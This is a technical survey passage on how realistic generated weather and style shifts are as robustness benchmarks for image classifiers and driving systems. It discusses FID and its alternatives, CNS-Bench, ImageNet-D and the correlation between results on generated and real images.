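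People rated both kinds of inpainted pictures as more realistic than the instruction-edited ones, and the differences were medium-sized. The second pass added a small improvement. All the edited pictures had already passed an automatic check that the road had kept its shape, so the ratings don't cover each method's worst results.

People rating realism on a five-point scale have to decide for themselves what "realistic" means. Some may look for blur, others for odd colours or impossible shadows. In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) used a more definite task, in which participants saw one picture at a time and said whether it was real or generated. The score is the human error rate, the share of pictures people get wrong. A rate of 50% means they do no better than guessing. More than 1,000 paid participants gave 207,000 answers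 about pictures from 41 generators.

This task also works for styles. A researcher could mix generated cartoons with ones that people drew and see whether participants can tell them apart, rather than asking whether a cartoon fox is "realistic", which hardly makes sense.

Stein and colleagues tested whether people mistake unusual pictures for fakes. They found no sign that people were more likely to misjudge real photographs that were rare for their collection. However, the collections contained ordinary objects, faces and bedrooms, so the result may not hold for pictures of extreme weather, such as a fox up to its neck in snow.

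### Why the least realistic pictures caused the most failures

Baresi and colleagues then tested four lane-keeping systems in the edited surroundings. The systems failed most often with instruction editing, the method that people rated least realistic. The team offers two explanations, which lead to opposite conclusions about the test.

The driving systems may have failed because the pictures were unrealistic. Many of the failures would then be false alarms, since the systems might have handled a real dust storm.

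The other explanation is that instruction editing produced a harder test because its pictures were less like those the systems had been trained on. The team measured this difference with a variational autoencoder trained to rebuild the training pictures, which tends to make larger errors on pictures that resemble them less. For instruction editing, the average error was 0.074 in familiar conditions, such as sunshine, and 0.218 in unfamiliar ones, such as a dust storm. For the two inpainting methods, it stayed between 0.067 and 0.082 in both. If so, the inpainted dust storms were too mild, and a real one might have caused the same failures as the edited ones.

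A high rebuilding error fits both explanations, because garish colours would raise it just as a convincing dust storm would. The familiar conditions are more informative, because there the three methods produced images almost equally far from the training pictures, but instruction editing still led to 35 failures, compared with 12 for inpainting and 22 for inpainting with the second pass. Distance, at least as the team measured it, therefore can't fully explain the failures, which lends some support to the idea of false alarms.

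The link between ratings and failures is also indirect. Diffusion models are too slow to redraw a drive in real time, so the team trained smaller networks to imitate their output and used these in the simulations. People therefore rated different pictures from the ones the driving systems received. Real recordings of a dust storm would be a much better way to decide between the explanations.

### The Fréchet Inception Distance

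Human ratings are expensive, so researchers usually report a statistical distance, and the most common one is FID. To compute it, they run a set of real images and a set of generated ones through Inception-v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet. For each image they record 2,048 numbers from a late layer of the network, which serve as a summary of its content. They then treat each set of summaries as a Gaussian distribution, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve, and compute the distance between the two:

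$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|_2^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here $\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$ are the averages for the real and the generated images. The matrices $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$ show how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

With only one number per image, the formula reduces to

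$$(\mu_r - \mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r - \sigma_g)^2$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Suppose the number measures how orange a fox is, and that real foxes average 50 with a standard deviation of 10. A generator that always draws a fox of exactly 50 gets the average right but scores 100, because its foxes don't vary. FID therefore penalises a lack of variety as well as poor pictures.

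Suppose another generator draws half its foxes at exactly 40 and half at exactly 60. Their average is 50 and their standard deviation is 10, so the distance is zero, even though none of them has the most typical colour. Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking FID*, ran a two-dimensional version of this experiment. They split a cloud of points into four groups and moved the groups steadily apart, keeping the overall average and spread the same. The Fréchet distance stayed at zero. They also ran three statistical tests on the Inception summaries of 30,000 ordinary photographs, and all three clearly rejected the assumption that the summaries follow a Gaussian distribution. This is expected because Inception-v3 was trained to sort images into 1,000 separate classes.

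FID also needs many images, because the matrix for each set has about 2.1 million distinct entries and small samples give poor estimates of them. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) shows that no unbiased estimator of FID exists, so the error doesn't average out over repeated samples. The size of the bias can depend on the generator, so FID can rank two generators in the wrong order even if both supply the same number of images, according to *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026).

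Stein and colleagues computed FID from 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images. CNS-Bench has 32,028 images at each scale, but they cover 100 classes and 14 shifts. That leaves about 23 images for each combination, such as foxes in heavy snow, which is too few for a meaningful FID.

A third weakness of FID is the network it relies on. Stein and colleagues found that the regions with the most influence on FID were typically outside the face in pictures of faces, and that a single object dominated in pictures of bedrooms. Judged by their human error rates, diffusion models produced the most convincing pictures on three of the four collections and did about as well as other generators on the fourth, faces. GANs nevertheless often had the better FID. This matters here because most redrawn images come from diffusion models.

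### Newer distances

The kernel inception distance (KID), which *Demystifying MMD GANs* introduced, drops the Gaussian assumption and has an unbiased estimator, but it still uses Inception-v3. Jayasumana and colleagues replace the network as well. Their measure, CMMD, describes each image with CLIP and compares the two sets with a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

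Here $x$ and $x'$ are two real images picked at random, $y$ and $y'$ are two generated ones, and $k$ is a similarity measure that falls towards zero as two images become less alike. The first two terms give the average similarity within each set, and the last subtracts the similarity between the sets. If the two sets have the same distribution, the terms cancel. CMMD is this value multiplied by 1,000.

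To compare the measures with human opinion, the team used Muse, a text-to-image generator that refines its pictures in steps. They let one version finish and stopped another early, then had three people judge each pair of pictures for 1,633 prompts. Lower is better for all three distances.

| Measure | Finished pictures | Stopped early |
|---|---|---|
| FID | 21.40 | 18.42 |
| KID | 0.0105 | 0.0080 |
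| CMMD | 0.721 | 0.951 |
| Preferred by people | 92.5% | 6.9% |

KID doesn't assume a Gaussian distribution, but it was wrong in the same way as FID here, which suggests that the error came more from the network than from the formula. Stein and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. With any given network, the Fréchet distance and the kernel distance ranked the generators almost identically, but replacing Inception-v3 with DINOv2 made the Fréchet distance agree with human judgement.

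Neither replacement solves every problem. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) points out that networks trained for recognition learn to ignore differences in texture and sharpness that people notice, and argues that versions of FID based on CLIP or DINO do the same. This could matter particularly for style shifts, because a measure that is insensitive to brushstrokes is a poor test of whether a painted fox looks like a real painting. CLIP may also miss details that matter outside everyday photography, as *M3-Score* (2026) argues for anatomical detail in medical images.

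The CNS-Bench filter relies on CLIP and DINOv2, so a distance based on either network might make the images that pass the filter look better than they are. *What FID Hides* (2026) lists two other new distances from the same year, MIND and ECS, which also avoid reducing each set of images to an average and a spread.

### What the scores say about redrawn images

Dünkel and colleagues used textual inversion to lower FID from 33.8 to 27.1, a result that covers only unshifted pictures. It supports the realism of the test's baseline, an ordinary fox in ordinary surroundings, but does not show whether the snow looks real. ResNet-50's accuracy also rose, which suggests that the pictures' effect on a classifier became more realistic too. The two results are not fully independent, because Inception-v3 and ResNet-50 were both trained on ImageNet.

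For the shifted images, the team's evidence of realism comes from training a classifier on them. They trained a ResNet-50 further on an equal mix of ImageNet photographs and generated images, and its accuracy on the real renditions in ImageNet-R rose from 27.3% to 37.6%, while its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 80.2% to 78.1%. The classifier learned something from the generated styles that carried over to real ones.

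Pictures can be useful for training without being realistic. *Benchmarking Segmentation Models with Mask-Preserved Attribute Editing* (2024) found that a segmentation model's score on generated snow scenes rose from 76.2 to 80.5 after training with AugMix. AugMix combines simple changes such as rotations and altered colours, and the resulting images do not look like real snow.

That 2024 work is an earlier version of the segmentation benchmark discussed above. Its pipeline, which the 2026 version calls Gen4Seg, redraws street photographs from the Cityscapes collection to show snow, rain, fog or darkness. Both versions compare the redrawn images with older data sets by measuring the FID of each against ACDC, a collection of real street photographs taken in good and bad weather. The 2026 comparison includes GenVal, which also uses diffusion; Multi-weather, which uses GANs; Fog Cityscapes, which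 adds simulated fog; and SHIFT, which comes from a driving simulator.

| Data set | Snow | Rain | Fog | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gen4Seg | 150.6 | 143.5 | 137.2 | 186.7 |
| GenVal | 164.6 | 172.0 | 155.1 | 181.6 |
| Multi-weather | 197.5 | 189.9 | – | 154.3 |
| Fog Cityscapes | – | – | 164.0 | – |
| SHIFT | – | 242.3 | 272.6 | 274.5 |

Gen4Seg has the lowest distance in snow, rain and fog. At night it does worse than the older GAN method and slightly worse than GenVal.

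The meaning of these numbers depends on which ACDC photographs were used as the reference. The 2026 version says they showed normal conditions. If so, the comparison would reward snow scenes that look snow-free, and a generator could improve its score by ignoring the instruction. The 2024 version gives identical figures for Gen4Seg but says the reference was the "corresponding real images", which suggests snowy photographs for snow and dark ones for night.

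The results fit the 2024 description better. Both versions list an FID of exactly zero for the real ACDC photographs in every kind of weather. A set of images has an FID of zero when compared with itself, but real snowy streets would score above zero against streets in clear weather. The figures for Multi-weather also support the 2024 description. When measured with CLIP, only 16% of its snow pictures matched a description of the snowy scene better than a description of the original one. Such faint snow should have been an advantage if the reference had been clear streets, yet Multi-weather has the worst score for snow. The 2026 description is therefore probably a mistake.

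Even with the right reference, the distances reflect more than the quality of the weather. Cityscapes and ACDC show different streets, so even perfect snow edits of Cityscapes photographs would differ from the ACDC photographs. The FID of the unedited Cityscapes photographs would help to show how much of the 150.6 comes from this difference. The figures of 150.6 and 27.1 also don't show that Gen4Seg's streets are less realistic than the foxes in CNS-Bench, because the two comparisons involve different subjects and numbers of images.

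The 2026 version attributes the poor result at night to diffusion models' difficulty with brightness and light. Stein and colleagues found that FID tends to rank GANs higher than people do, which suggests another possible cause. Having people compare the night scenes would show whether the older method really produced better ones.

### Physical plausibility

FID may not detect errors such as dry tyre tracks in a blizzard. It compares summary statistics for whole sets of images, using features from Inception-v3, which was trained to classify objects rather than to check whether a scene makes sense. People often miss such errors too unless asked about them, so it would help to ask specifically whether snow lies on upward-facing surfaces, whether distant objects are hazier than near ones, and whether the light fits the weather. Researchers could ask a multimodal model the same questions, but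 they would have to compare its answers with people's, as they do when such a model checks labels.

How much a physical error matters depends on the task. The tracks make no difference to a classifier that has to name the fox beside the road. But a driving system may use them to find its lane, and then the error changes what the test measures.

When a system drives through a simulation, the picture also has to match the car's behaviour. The method of Baresi and colleagues changes the camera image but not the tyres' grip. In a snow scene, the car would brake and corner as if the road were dry, although a slippery road might require a different steering angle. The team excluded snow and rain for this reason but kept "winter", which an image editor may well render as snow.

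### Whether people can see the shift

A picture can also be realistic in every sense but a poor test because the snow is barely visible. People found the shift clear in only 24% of CNS-Bench images at scale 1, compared with 84% at scale 2.5. These figures measure visibility rather than realism, since even unrealistic snow that looks like cotton wool is easy to identify.

Low visibility dilutes the measured accuracy drop. If people can see the shift in a share $v$ of the images, the average drop is

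$$D = v\,d_{\text{clear}} + (1-v)\,d_{\text{unclear}}$$

where $d_{\text{clear}}$ and $d_{\text{unclear}}$ are the drops on images with and without a clearly visible shift. ResNet-50 loses about 2 percentage points at scale 1 and 18 at scale 2.5. If the unclear shifts do no harm at all, the drop on the clear ones is 2 / 0.24, or about 8 points, at scale 1 and 18 / 0.84, or about 21 points, at scale 2.5.

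The measured drop grows ninefold between the two scales, while the drop on clearly shifted images grows less than threefold. Much of the apparent effect of severity would come from the shift being visible in more images. The estimates of 8 and 21 points are upper limits if the unclear shifts also reduce accuracy somewhat, which is possible because a classifier may react to changes that people don't notice.

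## What accuracy drops show about image classifiers

Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers on CNS-Bench, and all of them lost accuracy at the strongest setting of the shifts, which include snow and cartoon style. Some lost far less than others. ResNet-50 labelled 91% of the unshifted images correctly, 85% at scale 1.5 and 72% at scale 2.5. Which classifier looks most robust depends on the measure, the severity of the shift and the baseline.

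### Three measures of the loss

The simplest measure is the accuracy drop. For ResNet-50, it is 18 points at scale 2.5 (subtracting the rounded accuracies gives 19), but it averages only 6 points over all the scales because mild shifts barely reduce accuracy.

A second measure, the relative corruption error, comes from Hendrycks and Dietterich's work on computed corruptions. It compares a classifier's losses with those of AlexNet, a neural network from 2012:

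$$\mathrm{CE}_{\text{shift}} = \frac{\sum_s \left(E^{f}_{\text{shift},s} - E^{f}_{\text{shift},0}\right)}{\sum_s \left(E^{\text{alex}}_{\text{shift},s} - E^{\text{alex}}_{\text{shift},0}\right)}$$

Here $E^{f}_{\text{shift},s}$ is the error rate of classifier $f$ at scale $s$, and the scale-0 terms subtract the errors it makes without any shift. If AlexNet loses 60 points of accuracy in total over the five shifted scales and another classifier loses 36, the second classifier scores 0.6. The final score is the average over all the shifts. Dividing by AlexNet's losses stops one very hard shift from dominating that average, but it also gives a shift that barely lowers AlexNet's accuracy as much weight as one that lowers it severely.

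The failure point describes single pictures. It is the lowest scale at which a classifier gets a given picture wrong:

$$s = \min\{S \in \mathbb{R} \mid f(X(S)) \neq c\}$$

where $X(S)$ is the picture at scale $S$ and $c$ is its class. Suppose a classifier recognises a fox at scales 0, 0.5 and 1, calls it a dog at 1.5, and gets it right again at 2. Its failure point is 1.5, and the later recovery doesn't count. The share of pictures with a failure point at or below some scale can therefore be larger than the error rate at that scale. The benchmark also has only six scales, so a fox that the classifier would lose at 1.1 counts as a failure at 1.5.

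Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed (2022) had earlier applied a similar idea to handwritten digits in *Leveraging generative models to characterize the failure conditions of image classifiers*. They looked for "corner cases", the smallest degradations that turn a right answer into a wrong one. They started from an average digit of each class and changed one property in the generator until the classifier's confidence in the right answer fell to 50%. Some of these changes added noise, but others bent the digit's shape, which can also make the label wrong.

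### Which classifiers lose least

The table compares five classifiers with similar numbers of parameters, all trained on the same ImageNet photographs, and includes ResNet-50 for reference. The last column gives the ordinary corruption error, which compares total errors with AlexNet's without first subtracting errors on unshifted images. Lower is better in both error columns.

| Classifier | Unshifted accuracy | Accuracy at scale 2.5 | Relative corruption error | Corruption error |
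|---|---|---|---|---|
| VMamba | 91% | 80% | 0.574 | 0.371 |
| DeiT3-B | 91% | 79% | 0.610 | 0.396 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 93% | 79% | 0.686 | 0.359 |
| ResNet-152 | 89% | 73% | 0.790 | 0.498 |
| Plain ViT-B | 87% | 69% | 0.926 | 0.569 |
| ResNet-50 | 91% | 72% | 0.945 | 0.485 |

ResNet and ConvNeXt are convolutional networks, which pass small filters over the picture. ViT and DeiT3 are transformers, which divide the picture into patches and compare every patch with every other. VMamba is a state-space model, which scans the patches in order and updates a running summary.

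Dünkel and colleagues conclude that state-space models are more robust than transformers and convolutional networks. The evidence is thin because it comes from a single state-space model, VMamba, which finishes one percentage point ahead of DeiT3 and ConvNeXt at the strongest scale. The gap between two transformers, DeiT3-B and the plain ViT-B, is much larger. They have the same basic design and differ mainly in training, yet at scale 2.5 one drops 12 points and the other 18.

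That gap also affects the team's finding about self-supervised training, in which a network first learns from pictures without their labels. Three ViT-B models trained this way and then on labelled ImageNet photographs scored 0.636 (DINO), 0.669 (MoCo v3) and 0.732 (MAE), where lower is better. The plain ViT-B scored 0.926, and a version that first learned from a much larger labelled collection scored 0.722. The team infers that self-supervised training helps more than extra labelled data. But MAE did slightly worse than the model with extra labelled data, and DeiT3-B, which used only ImageNet and its labels, beat that model and all three self-supervised ones. A good training recipe seems to matter at least as much as learning without labels.

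Larger models usually lost less accuracy. In the DeiT3 family, the relative error fell from 0.747 for the smallest model (22 million parameters) to 0.582 for the largest (632 million). Larger models also do better on ordinary photographs, so the team calculated how size relates to accuracy on the shifted images when ordinary accuracy is held constant. The partial correlation was −0.358, so size by itself brought no benefit, and among equally accurate models the larger ones tended to do slightly worse. With only five sizes of DeiT3, the negative sign is less reliable than the finding of no benefit.

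A diffusion model used as a classifier can lose more accuracy than other classifiers, even on images generated by another diffusion model. It classifies a picture by trying each class name in turn and choosing the one that best helps it predict the noise in the picture. Dünkel and colleagues tested such a classifier on about 12,000 snow and cartoon images. Its accuracy dropped by an average of 10.6 points, compared with 7 for an ordinary ViT and 5 for MAE on the same images.

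All these figures come from 100 classes, so the team also ran ResNet-50 on snow and cartoon images of all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Accuracy without any shift was lower, but the average drops were similar. This is a reason to trust the benchmark's drops more than its absolute accuracies.

### How severity changes the order

In cartoon style, the compared architectures rank in the same order at every scale, though the gaps between them grow. In painting style, the order changes because the plain ViT loses less accuracy than the other architectures when the effect is weak and more when it is strong. A benchmark that used only one strength of painting style would have ranked the plain ViT near the top or the bottom, depending on the strength chosen. The team found similar reversals in ImageNet-C when they varied the contrast of photographs, so the reversals aren't limited to generated images.

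The choice of styles also affects the results. In *Stylized Meta-Album*, Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025) used style transfer to combine 20 styles with 20 classes in each of 12 collections. They compared training methods meant to make a classifier work equally well for every combination of class and style, and the ranking of the methods changed as they included more combinations.

As snow increases, classifiers misclassify a few more images at each step, but in cartoon style most failures begin around scale 1.5. Dünkel and colleagues explain that snow gradually adds a disturbance or hides part of the object, while a style can change the whole image. Some of the jump in cartoon style may also come from classifiers answering "comic book". The pattern also depends on architecture. In painting style, DeiT3's failures build up gradually, while ConvNeXt's rise sharply at scale 1.5.

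The sharp rise for cartoons may partly come from the generator's scale setting, because equal steps in scale needn't produce equal changes in the picture. If most pictures still look like photographs at scale 1 and like drawings at 1.5, a classifier that gets worse in proportion to the visible change would also seem to fail abruptly. The difference between DeiT3 and ConvNeXt is more reliable evidence, because both classifiers were tested on the same paintings.

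### How the baseline changes the order

By relative error, DeiT3-B (0.610) is more robust than ConvNeXt-B (0.686). After a correction for ordinary accuracy, the team found the opposite.

The correction works much like the effective robustness of Taori and colleagues. The team fitted a straight line that predicts shifted accuracy from ordinary accuracy and asked how far each classifier lies above or below it. Ordinary accuracy here apparently means accuracy on ImageNet photographs, whereas the relative error starts from unshifted generated images. The two baselines give different pictures of the same classifiers:

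| | ConvNeXt-B | DeiT3-B |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 83.8% | 83.7% |
| Generated images, no shift | 93% | 91% |
| Generated images, average of five shifted scales | 87.6% | 86.4% |
| Generated images, scale 2.5 | 79% | 79% |

ConvNeXt and DeiT3 have almost the same accuracy on photographs, so the line predicts the same shifted accuracy for both. ConvNeXt scores about a point higher than DeiT3 on the shifted images, so it ranks ahead by this measure. When the drop is measured from the generated baseline instead, ConvNeXt starts two points higher and ends level with DeiT3, so it loses more accuracy.

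Both calculations are valid. The drop from the generated baseline better measures the effect of the snow or the style, because it removes ConvNeXt's unexplained advantage on generated pictures. Someone choosing a classifier for bad conditions cares about the remaining accuracy, which is the same for the two classifiers at the strongest scale.

The slope of the line shows how much of a gain in accuracy on unshifted pictures carries over to shifted ones. In *Dataset Interfaces*, Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) measured it for 23 shifts, using generated pictures. "In the water" and "studio lighting" caused similar average drops in accuracy, but the slope was steeper for water. Lighting changes generally had lower slopes than background changes, so progress on ordinary pictures helps less with unusual lighting than with unusual backgrounds.

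### Why the drops on ImageNet-D are so large

Accuracy drops much further on ImageNet-D, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2024. ResNet-101 scored 12.6% on it, down from 67.7% on ImageNet, and the transformer ViT-L/16 scored 9.3%, down from 68.7%. These drops of 55 and 59 points are about three times ResNet-50's drop at the strongest scale of CNS-Bench.

The pictures show objects from 113 classes in unusual settings or materials. The team took 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials from an existing list and used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to draw every class with each of them, using prompts such as "a backpack in the wheat field". At this stage the pictures were easy for one version of CLIP, which recognised about 94–96% of them, compared with 75% of ImageNet photographs.

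To make the test harder, the team kept only the pictures that three versions of CLIP and a ResNet-50 all got wrong. One of those CLIP versions had recognised 94–96% of the generated pictures, so at most about 4–6% of them could be kept. Then 679 online workers checked the labels. They could accept a picture if they recognised the object or if it could serve the purpose of the labelled one, and they agreed in 91% of cases. The finished set has 4,835 pictures, of which 3,764 vary the background.

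This selection changes the meaning of the score. If $S$ is the set of pictures on which all four selecting models fail, a new classifier $f$ receives the score

$$P\big(f(x) = y \mid x \in S\big)$$

A new classifier might also get 95% of the whole pool right. It would still score 95% on the selected pictures if its errors were unrelated to those of the four selecting models, but zero if it made exactly the same errors. Its score depends mainly on how much its errors overlap with theirs, and only indirectly on how much a strange background affects it.

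As a control, Zhang and colleagues applied the same selection to ordinary ImageNet photographs, without changing the background or material. A version of CLIP that was not used in the selection fell from 68% on all the photographs to 11% on the selected ones, compared with 22% on ImageNet-D. Two chat models also did worse on the selected photographs than on ImageNet-D. The team reasonably presents this as evidence that generated pictures are about as good as real ones at exposing errors that models share. But it also means that selection alone can lower accuracy by more than 50 points, so the losses of 55 and 59 points are weak evidence about the effect of backgrounds.

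ImageNet-D is more useful as a set of hard images for comparing models. Classifiers that do better on ImageNet tend to do better on ImageNet-D too, and a ConvNeXt pretrained on a larger dataset beat one trained only on ImageNet. Low scores are harder to interpret. Training with DeepAugment, which distorts photographs in many ways, clearly helped a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, but its ImageNet-D score fell from 10.2% to 9.4%. The team infers that ImageNet-C doesn't reflect real robustness in this setting. However, a ResNet-50 had helped select the images, and a score near 10% leaves little room to detect harm from a change in training.

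### Whether the requested change caused the errors

CNS-Bench avoids this problem because it doesn't select images for being hard. But its accuracy drops can still have causes other than the snow or the style, as two predecessors from 2023 show.

Vendrow and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for "a photo of a plate in the grass" and found that a ResNet-50 recognised only 2% of the plates, mainly because they had no food on them. ImageNet's plates usually have food, and the generated plates were nearly all empty. When the team used textual inversion to generate plates like those in ImageNet, accuracy was 90% without the grass and 75% with it. With empty plates made in the same way, it fell to 6%. The team also photographed real plates, with and without food, on a table and in the grass, and the results confirmed the effect of the missing food.

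The generated plates were empty even when the prompt didn't mention grass, so a comparison with unshifted generated plates would have exposed the mistake. CNS-Bench makes that comparison and also uses textual inversion, but it can't remove a side effect that comes with the shift. A slider that adds snow could still remove the food from the plates, because few photographs show people eating in a snowstorm.

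The other forerunner, *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023), edited real photographs. It captioned each one, had a language model change one detail of the caption, and edited the photograph to match. In one example, the huskies pulling a sled became schnauzers, and ResNet-50 no longer recognised the dog sled. Across 15 classes, accuracy fell by 5.8 points for ResNet-50, 6.4 for a ViT and 4.2 for a ConvNeXt. Passing the photographs through the generator without editing them barely reduced accuracy, so ordinary reconstruction errors did not cause these drops. Background edits, which included weather, affected the classifiers' confidence most, followed by style changes.

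Wrong labels may explain much of these drops. Fifteen people checked a sample of 50 edited pictures, and on average they found the original label still plausible for 95% of them. If the other 5% were wrongly labelled and no classifier gave them the old label, accuracy on the correctly labelled pictures would be the measured accuracy divided by 0.95. For ConvNeXt that is 81.2 / 0.95, or 85.5%, which is almost what it scored on the original photographs. ResNet-50's loss would shrink to about 2 points. The sample is too small to settle the matter, but even a label error rate this low could produce a drop of 4 points.

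ImageNet-E, a third benchmark from the same year, changed the background of ImageNet photographs and the size, position and direction of the objects. According to *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing*, these edits also changed parts of the picture that should have stayed the same.

Image generators leave traces in their pictures that networks can detect. In *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a ResNet-50 trained to identify which of four generators had made a picture reached 100% accuracy, and it stayed well above chance even on heavily corrupted pictures. In CNS-Bench, the same generator draws the shifted and unshifted images, so any effect of its usual traces largely cancels out when one accuracy is subtracted from the other. But traces that the slider adds don't cancel out, and they may grow with the scale,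 as the snow does. A slider trained towards a neutral description and applied at the same scales would show how much the added traces lower accuracy.

### Generated weather against real weather

The most direct check is to compare generated weather with photographs of real weather. Dünkel and colleagues did this with OOD-CV, a collection of photographs that Zhao and colleagues sorted by what makes them unusual. They trained a ResNet-50 on its 8,627 training pictures of ten kinds of object, then used sliders to generate images of the same ten kinds in snow, fog and rain, at scales up to 3.

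On the generated pictures, accuracy stayed at about 95% up to scale 1.5. It began to fall at scale 2, most in fog. On 500 real weather photographs, the same classifier got 68.4% right, lower than its score on the generated pictures at any scale.

| Real weather | Photographs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 273 | 70.3% |
| Rain | 74 | 66.2% |
| Fog | 24 | 62.5% |
| Unclear | 129 | 66.7% |
| All | 500 | 68.4% |

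According to the team, the real photographs are harder for reasons unrelated to the weather. Some are noisy or small, and others show only part of the object or have something in front of it. If so, the 68.4% overstates the harm from weather, and the generated pictures isolate its effect better.

Accuracy may also stay high because the generated weather is too mild. In the main benchmark, people could clearly see the intended shift in only 49% of the images at scale 1.5. A classifier that scores 95% on such images may have been tested on very little snow.

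Faint weather can't account for the whole gap, however. Suppose that 49% of the generated pictures at scale 1.5 show clear weather and are as hard as the real photographs, while the other 51% are as easy as unshifted ones. The expected accuracy would be

$$0.49 \times 68.4\% + 0.51 \times 95\% \approx 82\%$$

The classifier scored about 95%, so even the pictures with clearly visible weather must have been much easier to classify than the photographs. Either the snow in the pictures did little to lower accuracy, or the photographs were difficult for other reasons, as the team believes.

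The 129 photographs with unclear weather give some support to the team's explanation. Dünkel and colleagues used CLIP to sort the photographs into snow, fog and rain, and CLIP tended to choose "unknown" when there was a little doubt. If weather caused most of the errors, the classifier would probably do better where the weather is hard to make out. It scored 66.7% on these photographs, no better than on the rest. This evidence is weak because weather that is hard to name may still hide an object.

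Another possible reason for the gap is that generated objects are unusually easy to recognise. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026), a ResNet-50 trained on pictures from the generator Flux-dev scored 95.5% on new Flux-dev pictures but 19.3% on real photographs. A ResNet-50 trained on real photographs scored 73.0% on other real photographs. The researchers take this as a strong hint that generated classes are easier to tell apart. A generated car probably looks more like a typical car than a photographed one, and it may remain recognisable under snow that would make a less typical car hard to identify.

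Testing the classifier on clear-weather photographs of the same ten kinds of object, taken from the same sources, would help show whether the weather lowers its accuracy. If it scored around 70% on those as well, the weather would have little effect. If it scored 95%, the generated weather would be too mild or too easy.

The gap in accuracy between real and generated pictures is too large to be chance, but there are too few real photographs to confirm that fog lowers accuracy more than snow or rain does. The classifier got 15 of the 24 fog photographs right, which is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 43% to 79%.

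How much the other faults in the redrawn images matter depends on the purpose of the test. An experimenter measuring the effect of snow alone has to remove them. A company testing how well its cameras will recognise objects in winter may want to keep some, such as poor light and partly hidden objects, because they often accompany bad weather.

### What training on the images adds

For styles, there is better evidence that the generated images have something in common with real ones. After further training on a mix that included CNS-Bench images, Dünkel and colleagues' ResNet-50 gained 10 percentage points in accuracy on the real renditions in ImageNet-R. Its starting accuracy of 27.3% was not unusually low, since *Fast and Useful* (2026) gives 25.4% for another ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet that could also answer with any of the 1,000 classes.

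Extra training can improve a classifier whatever the new pictures show, so any gain from generated pictures should be compared with a control. Zhang and colleagues did this for ImageNet-D by training ResNet-18, a small classifier, further and testing it on ObjectNet, a set of real photographs of objects in unusual positions and surroundings. Its accuracy rose from 21.5% to 26.1% with additional generated pictures and to 24.8% with additional ImageNet photographs, so most of the improvement would have come from more training of any kind.

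The same explanation fits the CNS-Bench result less well. Zhang and colleagues' ResNet-18 was still improving on ImageNet itself, but the ResNet-50 in CNS-Bench gained 10 points on ImageNet-R and lost 2 on ordinary photographs, so it seems to have learned something specific to renditions. The extra pictures were also well suited to this test, because the eight styles in CNS-Bench were largely modelled on those in ImageNet-R.

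The gain on ImageNet-R is evidence that style causes at least part of the accuracy drop on generated cartoons and sketches. If the classifier had failed only because of traces left by the generator, learning to handle those traces would not have helped it classify drawings made by people. There is no such evidence for weather, since ImageNet-R contains renditions and does not test changes in weather.

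### Whether the rankings carry over to real pictures

A generated test can misstate the size of an accuracy drop and still rank classifiers correctly. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026) says that, at a minimum, a model that ranks higher on real data should also rank higher on synthetic data. Researchers can check this by testing many models on both kinds of data and computing the correlation between the two sets of scores, which is 1 if they rise together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

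*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) compares how segmentation models perform under the simple computed corruptions of ImageNet-C with how they perform on the real street photographs in ACDC.

| Computed corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
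| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

The computed snow looks quite unlike real snow, yet it predicted the models' scores best. Computed frost, which lays a picture of frost over the photograph, predicted performance in real fog better than computed fog did. A test can therefore rank models well without looking realistic, and can rank them badly even if it is named after the real condition.

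The correlations compare scores, not drops, and models that are better in general tend to score higher on both kinds of pictures. Some of the 0.87 correlation for snow may therefore reflect general quality rather than anything specific to snow. The 0.35 for fog is more surprising, because general quality alone might be expected to produce a higher correlation.

*When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) used pictures from four current generators, including FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image. It found that error on generated pictures roughly tracked error on real ones, although a classifier could usually tell the two kinds apart. The paper also constructs a case in which a model does badly on real data but someone relying on synthetic data alone would not notice.

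None of these studies compares how classifiers rank on generated snow or cartoon-style images with how they rank on real examples. For styles, the roughly 40 classifiers from CNS-Bench could be tested on ImageNet-R, which has 30,000 images. Weather would need a much larger collection than OOD-CV's. OOD-CV has 24 fog photographs, so a single one changes accuracy by about four percentage points, while VMamba, DeiT3 and ConvNeXt are within about one point of each other at the strongest scale of CNS-Bench.

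## Segmentation and driving, where the label depends on layout

A class name survives changes of layout that break the pixel map of a segmentation model, because the map is wrong wherever an edge in the picture has moved. The usual score for these models, intersection over union (IoU), shows how much a small movement matters. For each class, it compares the pixels $P$ that the model assigns to the class with the pixels $G$ that belong to it on the map:

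$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|P \cap G|}{|P \cup G|}$$

The average over all classes is the mean IoU (mIoU), usually given as a percentage.

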